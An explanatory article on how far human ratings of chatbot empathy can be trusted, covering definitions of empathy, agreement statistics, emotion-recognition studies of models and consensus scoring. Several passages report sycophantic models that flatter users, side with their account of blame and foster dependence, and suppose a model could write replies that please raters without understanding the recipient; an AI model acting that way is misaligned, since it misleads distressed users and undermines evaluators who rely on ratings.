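# How reliable are human ratings of AI empathy when models may read emotions better than the raters?

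## What is judged when someone rates empathy

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many messages from people in distress. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. Researchers usually evaluate the answers by asking people to rate how empathetic they are. Developers can use these ratings to compare models and to train them to give the kinds of answers that raters score highest.

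All of this assumes that the rater can tell good support from bad. That assumption is harder to defend now that models match or exceed people on some tests of reading emotions, as in *Reading between the lines* (2026). An older problem is that people who rate empathy are often rating different things.

### Two replies to one message

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot late one evening. Their sister is getting married, and a cousin has let slip that she left them off the guest list. They write that the whole family is now against them.

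Two possible replies begin with "I'm so sorry. That must hurt a lot, and it makes sense that you feel rejected" and end with "You don't have to settle any of this tonight." Only the middle differs. The agreeing reply continues, "Your sister did this on purpose, and your family is backing her." The reframing reply continues, "You may not have the whole story yet, though. Venues have limits, and your cousin may have seen an early draft. Could you ask her?"

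Both replies use the same comforting words, but the agreeing reply adds endorsement, which means agreeing with a distressed person's account of who or what is to blame, as distinct from accepting the person's feelings. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Escalates Distress*, found that comfort and endorsement also vary separately in real model output. They scored 8,930 model responses to Reddit posts for nine behaviours, then used factor analysis, a method for finding which scores rise and fall together, to sort the behaviours into three groups. "Soothe" covers validating feelings, calming the person and expressing regard. "Reframe" covers offering other explanations and general psychological knowledge, and contradicting the user's view of who is to blame. "Endorse" covers stating the user's guesses as facts, joining in the blame and intensifying the emotion. The correlation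 between Soothe and Endorse was 0.04, so how soothing a reply is barely predicts whether it takes the user's side.

The agreeing reply isn't necessarily worse. Chi and colleagues point out that moral agreement can affirm someone others have treated unfairly, and the sister may have meant it. The writer has known her for decades and may have good reasons for thinking so that the message leaves out. The reply's weakness is that it presents a motive as fact based on one side of the story and a cousin's remark.

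### Three meanings of empathy

"Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science. Davis and his coauthors warn against the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Ratings of AI messages are prone to this mistake because at least three different things are called empathy.

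Emotion perception, which psychologists also call empathic accuracy, is correctly working out what another person feels from what they say or do. Empathic communication is acknowledging and responding to another person's feelings in words, so that they feel understood. Felt empathy is the inner experience of sharing another person's feeling or caring about it. Psychologists have long made similar distinctions. *Empathy* (2016), a survey of the field, separates working out another person's state, sharing that state and wanting to help.

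A rating of a text most directly measures empathic communication, since the words are all on the page, but it cannot measure felt empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) deliberately exclude empathy as a personal trait and note that nobody can observe intentions in a transcript.

Even in humans, how empathetic people feel is a poor guide to what they write. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues asked 968 people to support a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Scores on two questionnaires about the participants' own empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how well they wrote. After their conversations, 87% believed they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very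 much", but an AI judge rated only 9% that highly. The size of that gap is only as reliable as the AI judge's ratings, though in a follow-up 150 human raters tended to prefer the conversations it had scored higher.

Emotion perception is harder to rate. "That must hurt a lot" is very weak evidence of it, because the sentence would fit almost any sad message. A reply that names a feeling the writer left out reveals more. Suppose the writer quarrelled badly with their sister last year and is mostly ashamed. A reply that gently raised the possibility of guilt would be perceptive. The same reply would be presumptuous if the writer had no such history, and a rater who has only the message cannot easily tell which it is. This problem affects the upper end of rating scales. Chi and colleagues' rubric gives its highest validation score to replies that identify underlying emotions the person has not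 named. To award that score correctly, the rater also has to work out the unspoken feeling.

### Three standards of good support

Even if the raters could read the writer's feelings perfectly, they could still disagree about the two replies, because people can reasonably hold different standards for what support should achieve.

One standard is whether the recipient feels understood. The agreeing reply probably does better on this standard, because it accepts the writer's whole account, while a hurt person may hear "you may not have the whole story" as doubt. The case for this standard is that only the recipient knows how a reply came across to them, and that a person who feels unheard may stop listening to anything else. But the agreeing reply may not always do better, because people can take disagreement well if it is worded well. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues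 (2026) took comments telling Reddit posters they were in the wrong, and had language models rewrite them to acknowledge the poster's perspective but keep the verdict. Their 200 participants rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale of quality, and expected posters to be more likely to listen to the rewritten versions. For comments originally written by a model, the gain was only 0.13 points. The participants were onlookers, though, and the posters themselves might have felt differently.

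A second standard comes from the professional norms of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons for change. Its practitioners have a detailed scoring system for recorded sessions. In *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015) define empathy as how far the clinician understands, or tries to understand, the client's perspective. They tell coders to keep it separate from sympathy, warmth, support and "client advocacy". The agreeing reply therefore gets no credit for siding with the writer against the sister. The reframing reply would not score highly either, because it moves on to guest numbers without exploring what the rejection means to the writer. A coder could reasonably give both a low score. The rubric by Chi and colleagues separates them much more sharply, because it has a scale for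 treating another person's motives as known, as the agreeing reply does.

Professional norms are appealing because they draw on many cases, while a recipient has only one, and because a supervisor can apply them before anyone acts on the message. But they are a stand-in for outcomes, since a norm is worth following only if people who receive that kind of support do better. There is also no single set of norms. Kumar and colleagues (2025) use four frameworks for empathic communication and say that none has universal agreement.

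The remaining question is how the recipient fares later. In *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, participants watched a film and then talked to a listener, who responded in one of several ways. Comforting responses made them feel closer to the listener and less lonely, and gave them the impression that they felt better. But they recovered emotionally only when the listener stimulated what the paper calls "cognitive work". That favours the reframing reply, or at least a more patient version of it.

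Evidence from AI conversations also supports this. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss real conflicts from their own lives with a model. For some participants the model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the conflict and more eager to keep using it. A developer who measured only whether people wanted to use the model again would have judged it a success and missed the other two effects.

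Willingness to repair a conflict is still only an intention, and repair is good only where the relationship deserves it. If the sister has bullied the writer for years, the reply that agrees with the writer might help more in the long run. Later outcomes arguably best reflect the purpose of support, and they can reveal harm from a reply that felt pleasant at the time. But they are slow and noisy to measure. After six months, the wedding itself will have affected the writer far more than one chatbot message.

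### The four judges and their questions

Nearly all the ratings come from four kinds of judge. The recipient is the person who asked for support and received the message. A lay rater has no relevant professional training and scores messages addressed to someone else, often for a small payment on an online platform. An expert rater is a clinician, counsellor or communication researcher who scores by professional standards. An AI judge is a language model instructed to score messages in place of a human.

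Of the four raters, only the recipient knows the sister. The others work from the text, and lay raters often miss endorsement even when researchers ask them to look for it. None of the four can tell at the time of reading how things will turn out. To find out, researchers have to follow up later with an outcome measure, such as a scale of symptoms or loneliness.

The wording of the question also determines which standard a judge applies. In one of the frameworks that Kumar and colleagues compared in 2025, raters estimate how far a response "would make the discloser feel understood", so they have to guess at the recipient's own standard. In another, they rate how far the supporter gave unsolicited advice, which applies a professional norm and requires no guess about the recipient.

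AI judges get their standard from a prompt. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses one that has a model score counselling responses from 1 to 5. A response earns 4 if it is "warm, validating, and responsive to the emotional need", and the model must not confuse empathy with correctness or safety. Whether the sister acted on purpose is a matter of correctness, so a judge that followed this prompt would have no reason to mark the agreeing reply down. The counselling manual also has a five-point scale headed "Empathy", but warmth does not count there. A 4 therefore means something different on each scale, and averaging the two scores would commit the jingle fallacy.

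### Agreement between raters

Researchers assess empathy scores for reliability and validity. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters' scores for the same messages agree, beyond what chance would produce. Validity is whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure. Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. For example, if most people mistake confident agreement in a message for understanding, adding more raters will make the average score more stable but not more accurate.

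Isley and colleagues describe a validity problem with the way researchers have measured "social sycophancy", by checking responses for signs such as validation, positivity and indirectness. When a model rewrote human comments to be more receptive, the sycophancy scores rose sharply, even though 97.9% of the rewrites kept the verdict against the poster. The measure counted courtesy as well as deference. By the same logic, it could penalise the reframing reply for "it makes sense that you feel rejected", although saying so concedes nothing about the sister.

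Reliability is easier to put a number on, but the numbers can mislead. Suppose two raters label 100 replies as empathic or not and agree on 80 of them. That sounds respectable. Some of the agreement would have happened anyway, though, and how much depends on how freely the raters use the label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the most that this difference could have been:

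kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If two raters each call 70 of 100 replies empathic, they would agree on 58% of replies by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If each calls 90 empathic, chance agreement rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which is higher than their actual agreement of 80%.

| | Each rater calls 70 empathic | Each rater calls 90 empathic |
|---|---|---|
| Both say empathic | 60 | 80 |
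| The raters disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Both say not empathic | 20 | 0 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | −0.11 |

The zero in the right-hand column explains the result. Each of those raters said no to ten replies, but never to the same one, so their 80% agreement came entirely from both saying yes to most replies. If both had said yes to all 100 replies, chance agreement would be 100% and kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

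Most empathy scales have more than two steps, and on a five-point scale, raters who give a 4 and a 5 disagree less than raters who give a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa therefore penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the squared weights that Kumar and colleagues use, a one-point gap counts as 1, a two-point gap as 4 and a four-point gap as 16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The labels for values in between, such as "moderate" and "substantial", are conventions. Kumar and colleagues call them arbitrary and prefer to compare each kappa with what experts achieve on the same question.

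Kappa compares two sets of scores at a time. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, but works for any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so a value below 0 means that the raters disagreed more than expected by chance.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between messages rather than differences between raters or error. An ICC of 0.30 for single raters means that 30% of the variation in their scores comes from the messages. In the version that Chi and colleagues report for lay raters, a rater who consistently scores a point above everyone else adds to the other 70%.

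The ICC is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the messages, so it falls when the messages are similar, even if the raters are rarely more than a point apart. Language models tend to write replies that nearly everyone finds warm, and their scores therefore bunch near the top of the scale (a ceiling effect). A low ICC on such replies may mean that the raters cannot tell good replies from bad ones, or that the scale leaves them little room to show differences. One has to look at the spread of the scores to find out which.

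## Tests of whether models read emotions better than people do

Researchers compare how well models and people read emotions by showing both the same story, photograph or recording and asking what the person in it feels. They score the answers against a key, and what a high score means depends on where the key came from.

### Where the correct answers come from

Some tests take their answer keys from a theory. In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves the company, and test-takers choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer key is based on appraisal theory, which holds that each emotion follows from a particular way of judging an event. Relief is correct because it follows when something unpleasant ends. Alfonso is fictional, so nobody can check this answer against what he felt. A real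 employee who wanted the supervisor's job might mostly feel hope, which the test counts as wrong.

Other tests use answer keys based on experts' judgments. In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Management, Surbhi starts a job where nobody is very friendly. He could see his own friends after work, concentrate on the job, make an effort to be friendly himself, or leave. Experts decided which action would be most effective. A model's score is how often it agrees with those experts, so the score cannot show that the model is better than they are.

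Consensus scoring treats the answer most people, or most experts, gave as correct, so anyone who reads a situation better than the majority loses marks. The correct answer can also come from the person who had the feeling. That comes closest to what matters in emotional support, although people sometimes misremember or mislabel their own feelings and nobody else can check. With recordings of actors, the correct answer is usually the emotion the actor was trying to convey.

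### Emotional intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave these two tests and three others to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, each time in a new conversation. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. The team ran the models in December 2024 and January 2025, so all six are now old.

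| What the test covers | Source of the key | Six models | Original sample | Online adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding emotions | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% | 63% (short form) |
| Managing emotions | Experts | 78% | 52% | 69% (short form) |
| Recognising blended emotions | Theory and research on emotional cues | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | Classification of coping strategies | 86% | 56% | 54% |
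| Managing other people's emotions at work | Conflict management theory | 75% | 45% | 54% |

The original samples came mostly from universities and don't represent adults in general. Two hundred Australian undergraduates took the first test, and 112 of them also took the second. Students and university staff, with an average age of 22, took the two workplace tests, which are about bosses, clients and deadlines. Only the test of blended emotions used a broader group, 180 workers from an online platform.

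The students' youth does not fully explain the models' lead over them. The last column of the table shows scores for British and American adults whom Schlegel and colleagues recruited for another part of the study. The average age in each group was between 35 and 39. These adults scored 62% overall. On the three tests that they and the models both took in full, the adults averaged 59% and the models 82%.

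The models' lead is smaller against a stronger group of students. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) compared models with 118 psychology students at the University of Sydney, who had averaged 71% on the emotion understanding test. GPT-4o scored 80%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%, so only GPT-4o was clearly ahead. The paper also reports that the best models outscored people on a test about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings, though the best human group on that test was British eight-year-olds.

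The largest gaps in the table, 30 points each, are on the two workplace tests, and the questions themselves may be part of the reason. In one item, your boss complains that you neglected other projects while you finished an important one, and you choose the two thoughts, out of four, that best reflect what you would think. Remembering the client's praise earns half a point, and thinking that your boss is always unfair earns nothing. Someone who knows that brooding doesn't help may still admit to brooding. A model has no such habits to admit to, and Schlegel and colleagues say it was instructed to choose the correct response. The human samples scored 56% and 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from choosing two thoughts at random. It seems more likely that many people were reporting unhelpful habits than that they couldn't tell helpful thoughts from unhelpful ones.

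The models may also have seen the answers in their training data, since the full item lists for the first three tests in the table are online. Schlegel and colleagues do not discuss this among their limitations. Their results give weak evidence against it as the main explanation, because the models scored highest on the items about regulating one's own emotions, which are under copyright. The evidence is weak because copyright doesn't keep a text out of training data.

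Their second experiment is more persuasive. They asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests, with answers, and gave both versions to 467 adults. The adults scored 63% on the new versions and 62% on the originals. Other participants compared the scenarios in pairs and found no close match among the originals for 88% of the new ones. ChatGPT-4 could not have written these tests from memorised answers alone, although it had just worked through the originals and had its mistakes corrected.

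The new versions still varied in quality. People scored 93% on the new emotion management test, so it was too easy to be useful. They scored 47% on the new test of blended emotions, where few people chose the answer marked correct on several items. Either those items were subtle or ChatGPT-4 had marked the wrong answer as correct, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

It is also unclear whether these tests measure a single emotion-reading skill. Among the online adults, the average correlation between a person's result on one item and their total for that test was only 0.18. Scores on the emotion understanding test correlated 0.37 with a vocabulary test, so they may partly reflect knowing exactly what words such as "relief" and "regret" mean. That knowledge helps in writing to someone in distress, but language models could be expected to have it.

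Scoring by vocabulary is even more of a problem in the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, on which people describe in their own words how the characters in 20 scenarios would feel. The scoring manual assigns points to the emotional states that an answer names. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues, 2024) reported that ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97 out of 100, against averages of 56 for French men and 59 for French women. When told that a doctor had phoned with news of a mother's death, Bard listed shock, grief, sadness, anger, guilt and confusion. Many bereaved people feel several of these, so a list that long will probably include some of what any one of them feels. But it doesn't show which emotions a particular person feels, and a supporter has to work that out before responding.

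### What authors say their own posts express

Both models and humans do much worse on tests that use real people's accounts of their own emotions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. The writers marked every emotion they believed each of their posts expressed, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". For each post, six other people then tried to identify the writer's emotions. Three of them shared the writer's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

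Li and colleagues scored the readers mainly by F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the emotions marked by the reader that the author had also marked. Recall is the share of the author's emotions that the reader found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. For instance, one person in the study posted "Introducing Toki! :) He's a ringneck dove" and marked love, excitement and optimism. A reader who marked love and joy would have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.40.

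The models' average F1 across emotions was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for human raters who were demographically similar to the post's author and 0.28 for those who were different. Kappa between readers and authors ranged only from 0 to 0.45 for individual emotions, whether the readers were people or models. For at least half of the posts, the author had marked none of the emotions that most of the demographically different raters agreed on.

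The models led because they found more of the correct emotions, with an average recall of 0.50 against 0.29 for similar raters. Average precision was 0.38 for both, so an emotion marked by a model was no more likely to be correct than one marked by a similar person. The voting rule may also have helped the models. An emotion counted for a group only if most of its members marked it, and the models agreed with one another more than the people did, so the rule probably excluded more of the people's correct guesses.

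On grief, sadness and curiosity, similar humans did as well as the models or better. This exception is important because people often bring grief and sadness to a supporter, although results for a single emotion may rest on few posts. Shared experience might partly explain it. If so, a description of the author is a poor substitute for shared experience, because typical scores hardly changed when Li and colleagues told the models each author's age, gender and race.

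Realisation, relief and "neutral" were hard for every kind of reader to identify. Relief is the right answer in the Alfonso item, but that scenario contains exactly what a reader needs to infer it. A real post may come from the middle of a Reddit argument, or mention a new job but not the old one. Li and colleagues found that readers did best when a post used plain words such as "happy" or "thank you", and did badly when it gave few cues or lacked its surrounding conversation.

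The labels people gave their own posts are also imperfect. They marked what they thought a post expressed, which may differ from what they felt, and some posts were up to a year old. Many writers chose "neutral" for posts with obvious emotional language, and some labels looked spurious to the researchers. A writer who labeled the same posts again a month later would probably not match their first answers exactly, so an F1 of 1 is not a realistic target. Even so, this test comes closest of these to the position of a rater who sees one message from a stranger, and the writers had not marked most of the feelings that the raters picked.

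*Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images* (Alrasheed, Alghihab and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which human evaluators consistently preferred GPT-4's emotion labels to those of human annotators. The evaluators may well have been right that GPT-4's labels were better. But a more convincing label can still be wrong about what the writer felt, and that error is easy to miss without the writer's own answer.

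### Predicting what other people think

Models do best when the task is to predict a group's opinion. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 combinations of a behaviour and a place, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. A sample of 555 Americans had rated how appropriate these were from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each combination. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer to the true averages than the ratings of any of the 555 people. Later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of them, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

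The usual objection to consensus scoring doesn't apply here, because the question is what the majority thinks. The comparison is still uneven, because the models estimated an average while the people gave their own opinions, and anyone with an unusual opinion counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend this by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are already estimating a shared norm. That is plausible for belching in church but less so for crying on a bus, where people may hold a view they know others don't share. In a fairer test, people would also estimate the average.

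GPT-4.5's largest errors were odd. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people rated it 7.7, and it rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4. Different models' errors were correlated, so averaging several models would not remove them.

These results are relevant to empathy ratings because a model that can predict what most people approve of could use that ability to write a reply that most raters will like. It could do this without knowing any more about the recipient than the raters do.

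Film scenes are a harder test, because the viewer has to work out what is happening between people before judging it. In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people to score 468 film stills and 234 short clips for social features such as crying, moral righteousness and ignoring someone. Ten people scored each feature of each scene. GPT-4.1's scores correlated 0.74 with the human average for both stills and clips. A single viewer's scores correlated less well with the other viewers' average, at 0.59 for stills and 0.66 for clips.

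The average of five people's scores correlated 0.75 with the average of another five for stills, and 0.81 for clips. GPT-4.1 therefore roughly matched a five-person panel on stills and fell short of one on clips, even though Santavirta and colleagues had averaged its scores over five runs. This matters for anyone deciding how to rate messages, since a model that outperforms one lay rater may not outperform the average of five.

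The model fell short on clips partly because it received only eight still frames and a transcript, with no sound. It predictably did poorly on yelling and whispering. Its lowest correlation, 0.27, was for ignoring someone, which people show mainly by what they don't do. It also tended to give lower scores than viewers did to features they found only faintly present. In a supportive conversation, the equivalent would be missing mild distress.

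### Faces, gestures, voices and video

Models have quickly improved at reading faces, but their ability varies widely. Elyoseph and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which test-takers see a photograph of a person's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. It scored 26 and 27 out of 36 in two attempts, about the same as the British average of 26.2. Bard scored 10 and 12, and guessing would give 9. In Williams and Rosman's comparison on another eye-region test, GPT-4o averaged 83% and master's students in Milan averaged 67%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 40%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised happiness 6% of the time.

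Gestures and voices have had less attention. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemini models that were current in early 2025 on recordings of professional actors. The gesture clips showed the actors from the neck down. In the voice recordings, they spoke meaningless sentences, so only their tone could convey the emotion. The human scores came from the studies that first validated the recordings.

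| | Humans | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, all | 77% | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| Gestures, positive emotions | 76% | 64% | 80% | 85% |
| Gestures, negative emotions | 77% | 53% | 51% | 59% |
| Voice, all | 45% | 36% | 45% | 47% |
| Voice, positive emotions | 45% | 36% | 57% | 53% |
| Voice, negative emotions | 46% | 38% | 43% | 44% |

The two newer models recognised emotions from voices about as well as people did, though people were right less than half the time. All three models were worse than people at gestures, especially for negative emotions. They often mistook sadness for disgust and fear for shame, and none recognised "hurt" from gestures. These details rest on only two recordings per emotion, each of which Piterman and colleagues ran 20 times. The repeated runs measure how consistently a model responds to the same clip, but give little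 indication of how it would do with a different one.

The difference between positive and negative emotions is broader and more worrying. People recognised both equally well, but the newer models were much better at recognising positive emotions than negative ones, by 29 points for Gemini 2 Flash on gestures and 27 for Gemini 2 Pro. Piterman and colleagues suspect the cause is preference-based training, which uses people's ratings to train models, because it can reward agreeable answers and discourage engagement with distressing content. They did not test this, and they point out that doing so would require comparing the same model before and after that training. Another possible explanation is that positive expressions are more common in the training data.

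More recent models still make many mistakes about emotions in video. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,314 questions about 2,524 videos, covering both the emotions people express in the videos and those the videos evoke in viewers. On yes-or-no questions about the emotions evoked by a single video, GPT-5.4 was right 68% of the time and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the questions compared two videos, the scores fell to 58% and 53%. Both models were given the images without the sound. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage, because Gao and colleagues had used it to draft emotion labels, which people then checked. Both models have since had successors, but these August 2026 results are a reason not to assume that success on written scenarios carries over to video.

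### Typical raters and experts

There is good evidence that models outperform a typical lay rater on written scenarios. It covers several models and tests, and it holds for online adults similar to the people paid to rate AI messages. On real posts, the models' advantage is smaller, and both models and people do badly.

These comparisons don't establish whether models read emotions better than experts, because the human scores came from students, online workers and other volunteers. The closest to professionals were psychology students, who matched one leading model of the time on the emotion understanding test and nearly matched another. Experts mainly supplied an answer key. Models disagree with the expert answers on 22% of the emotion management test, and the scoring method would count every disagreement as a model error even if some were the experts' mistakes.

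Therapy transcripts are closer to the work that experts do. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* compares Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores for nine emotions in 450 utterances from psychotherapy sessions with those of six human raters. The intraclass correlation between the model and the raters averaged 0.74. It was highest for emotions with distinctive wording, such as disgust, enjoyment and anger (about 0.80 each), and lower for sadness, at 0.73. This level of agreement is respectable and suggests that the model could do much of the raters' work. It can't show that the model reads clients better than the raters do, because their scores were treated as the correct answers. Testing that would require the clients' own accounts of what they felt, and therapists' guesses to compare with the model's.

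Most of these tests also leave out a good supporter's ability to ask questions. Li and colleagues' readers had to guess from a single post. A chatbot that hears from someone left off their sister's guest list can ask how things have been between them, and may learn about last year's quarrel. Schlegel and colleagues note that studies of models' social abilities often rely on responses to single prompts. A model could do well on all such tests without ever asking a useful question, and a model that guessed less well from one message might understand the person better by the third because it asked.

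## What raters can establish about a system that reads emotions better than they do

On written tests of emotion reading, models now outscore the kind of people who usually rate them. Most real messages have no answer key, so researchers use the majority opinion of raters instead. A model then gets a lower score when it correctly identifies an emotion that most raters miss.

### Why consensus scoring cannot reward better insight

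Suppose raters answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this writer ashamed?", and their majority answer is right on 80. A model is right on 90. If the model's mistakes are independent of the majority's, both are right on 72 questions (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 2 (0.1 × 0.2). They agree on all 74, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Graded against the majority's answers, this more accurate model scores 74%, while a model that copied the majority would score 100%.

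| Model | True accuracy | Score against the majority's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Makes its own mistakes | 80% | 68% |
| Makes its own mistakes | 90% | 74% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 80% |
| Copies the majority | 80% | 100% |

Consensus scoring is still useful for comparing models whose mistakes differ from the raters', because the more accurate model scores higher. But a perfect model gets only 80%, and a model can score above 80% only by repeating some of the raters' mistakes. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether a model read the emotions correctly or imitated the raters. Imitation is a realistic worry because, in Strimling and colleagues' study, leading models predicted Americans' average views of social norms better than nearly all of the individual Americans did.

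Giving partial credit for minority answers doesn't solve the problem. *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (Barchard and Russell, 2006) describes a photograph of a face that 60% of people call sad, 20% scared, 15% angry and 5% happy. Under "mode" scoring, "sad" gets 1 point and every other answer gets 0. Under "proportion" scoring, each answer gets the share of people who chose it, so "sad" gets 0.60 and "scared" 0.20. If the person in the photograph was scared, someone who noticed gets nothing under mode scoring and a third of the majority's points under proportion scoring.

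Barchard and Russell prefer proportion scoring because mode scoring tends to penalise any small group whose most common answer differs from the majority's. They point out that this becomes absurd when the group consists of experts. Proportion scoring avoids that bias in most cases, since a small group can earn points for its less common answers. The majority's answer still earns the most on every question, though, so a person or model with unusual insight cannot score higher by departing from it.

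### The dispute over the MSCEIT

Psychologists were debating how to score tests of emotional intelligence long before language models could take them. The Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) measures emotional intelligence as an ability, with questions such as how much happiness a face shows. Its developers originally scored it by consensus. In 2001, Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews criticised an earlier test by the same team. When they scored that test using the public's answers as the key, and then using experts' answers, the two sets of general scores correlated only 0.26. They suggested that the test might measure conformity, and that sometimes "it is the nonconformist who should be deemed emotionally intelligent".

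The test's developers, Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, replied the same year in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence*. They pointed out that the "experts" had been just two of the test's authors. For the new MSCEIT, they had instead asked 21 members of an international society of emotion researchers. When they scored more than 2,000 people with both keys, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98.

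They also argued that consensus means more in the study of emotions than in physics. Most people can be wrong about whether heavy objects fall faster, because physical laws don't depend on what people think, but emotional meanings come partly from how people generally respond to events. People therefore become experts on emotions partly by studying the consensus. Mayer and colleagues offered a possible exception. If asked why Billy beat up Bobby, most people would probably say that Billy was unhappy with himself. Some research suggests that bullies tend to have high self-esteem, so consensus scoring would mark the better-informed answer wrong.

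Their argument works better for the meanings of emotion words than for the feelings of a particular person. People's use of the word "relief" determines its meaning, but a survey sample's opinion doesn't determine whether someone felt relief last Tuesday. The correlation of 0.98 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the 21 experts had been 21 random members of the public, their key would still have resembled the public's. And two keys can rank people almost identically while differing on a few questions, which may be the ones that need expertise.

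Some evidence suggests that the experts were more than a random sample. Mayer, Salovey and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Emotional Intelligence With the MSCEIT V2.0*, found that the experts agreed with one another more than 2,112 members of the public did, particularly on questions where research gives clearer answers. In their rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, the critics acknowledged that the scoring methods now agreed better but still called scoring "problematic". The developers were still defending their methods in 2012, in *The validity of the MSCEIT*.

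By 2025, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues had revised the MSCEIT, their test of emotional intelligence. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* recounts the objection that a general consensus might miss unusually perceptive people, and the criticism that the old test measured people of high ability less precisely than people of low ability. For the new version, eight psychologists who had published research in the area consulted manuals summarising the evidence, discussed their disagreements and dropped questions that had no clear answer.

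This is an improvement because a research finding can now overrule a popular belief, but the panel still supplies the answer key, so the limit remains. Dropping contested questions may also remove some that could have revealed a reader better than the panel. The developers had earlier tried using the answers of the person who had the feeling, but abandoned this partly because some people respond idiosyncratically. That makes sense for a general test, but someone offering support has to read idiosyncratic feelings too.

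### What more raters can fix

People often respond to unreliable ratings by collecting more of them, which works well when the raters make different mistakes. Suppose each rater is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. In a group of three, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 25 raters, the majority is right about 85% of the time.

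Now suppose the same 30% of questions fool every rater, perhaps because a cheerful tone hides distress. Each rater is still right on 60% of questions overall, but the majority can be right on at most 70%.

| Number of raters | Majority is right if mistakes are independent | Majority is right if the same 30% of questions fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 66% |
| 25 | 85% | 70% |
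| 101 | 98% | 70% |

With three raters, shared mistakes make almost no difference to the result. A researcher who went from one rater to three would see a substantial improvement whether or not the raters shared mistakes, and couldn't tell that the improvement would soon stop if they did.

The same problem affects reliability statistics. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of several raters:

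reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater. One study of psychiatrists found a single-rater reliability of 0.204. By the formula, the average of three such raters has a reliability of 0.435 (0.612 / 1.408), and it takes 12 raters to reach 0.75. Psychologists use the same formula for test length, with questions in place of raters. Mayer and colleagues cited it in 2001 when they argued that a longer test is nearly always more reliable.

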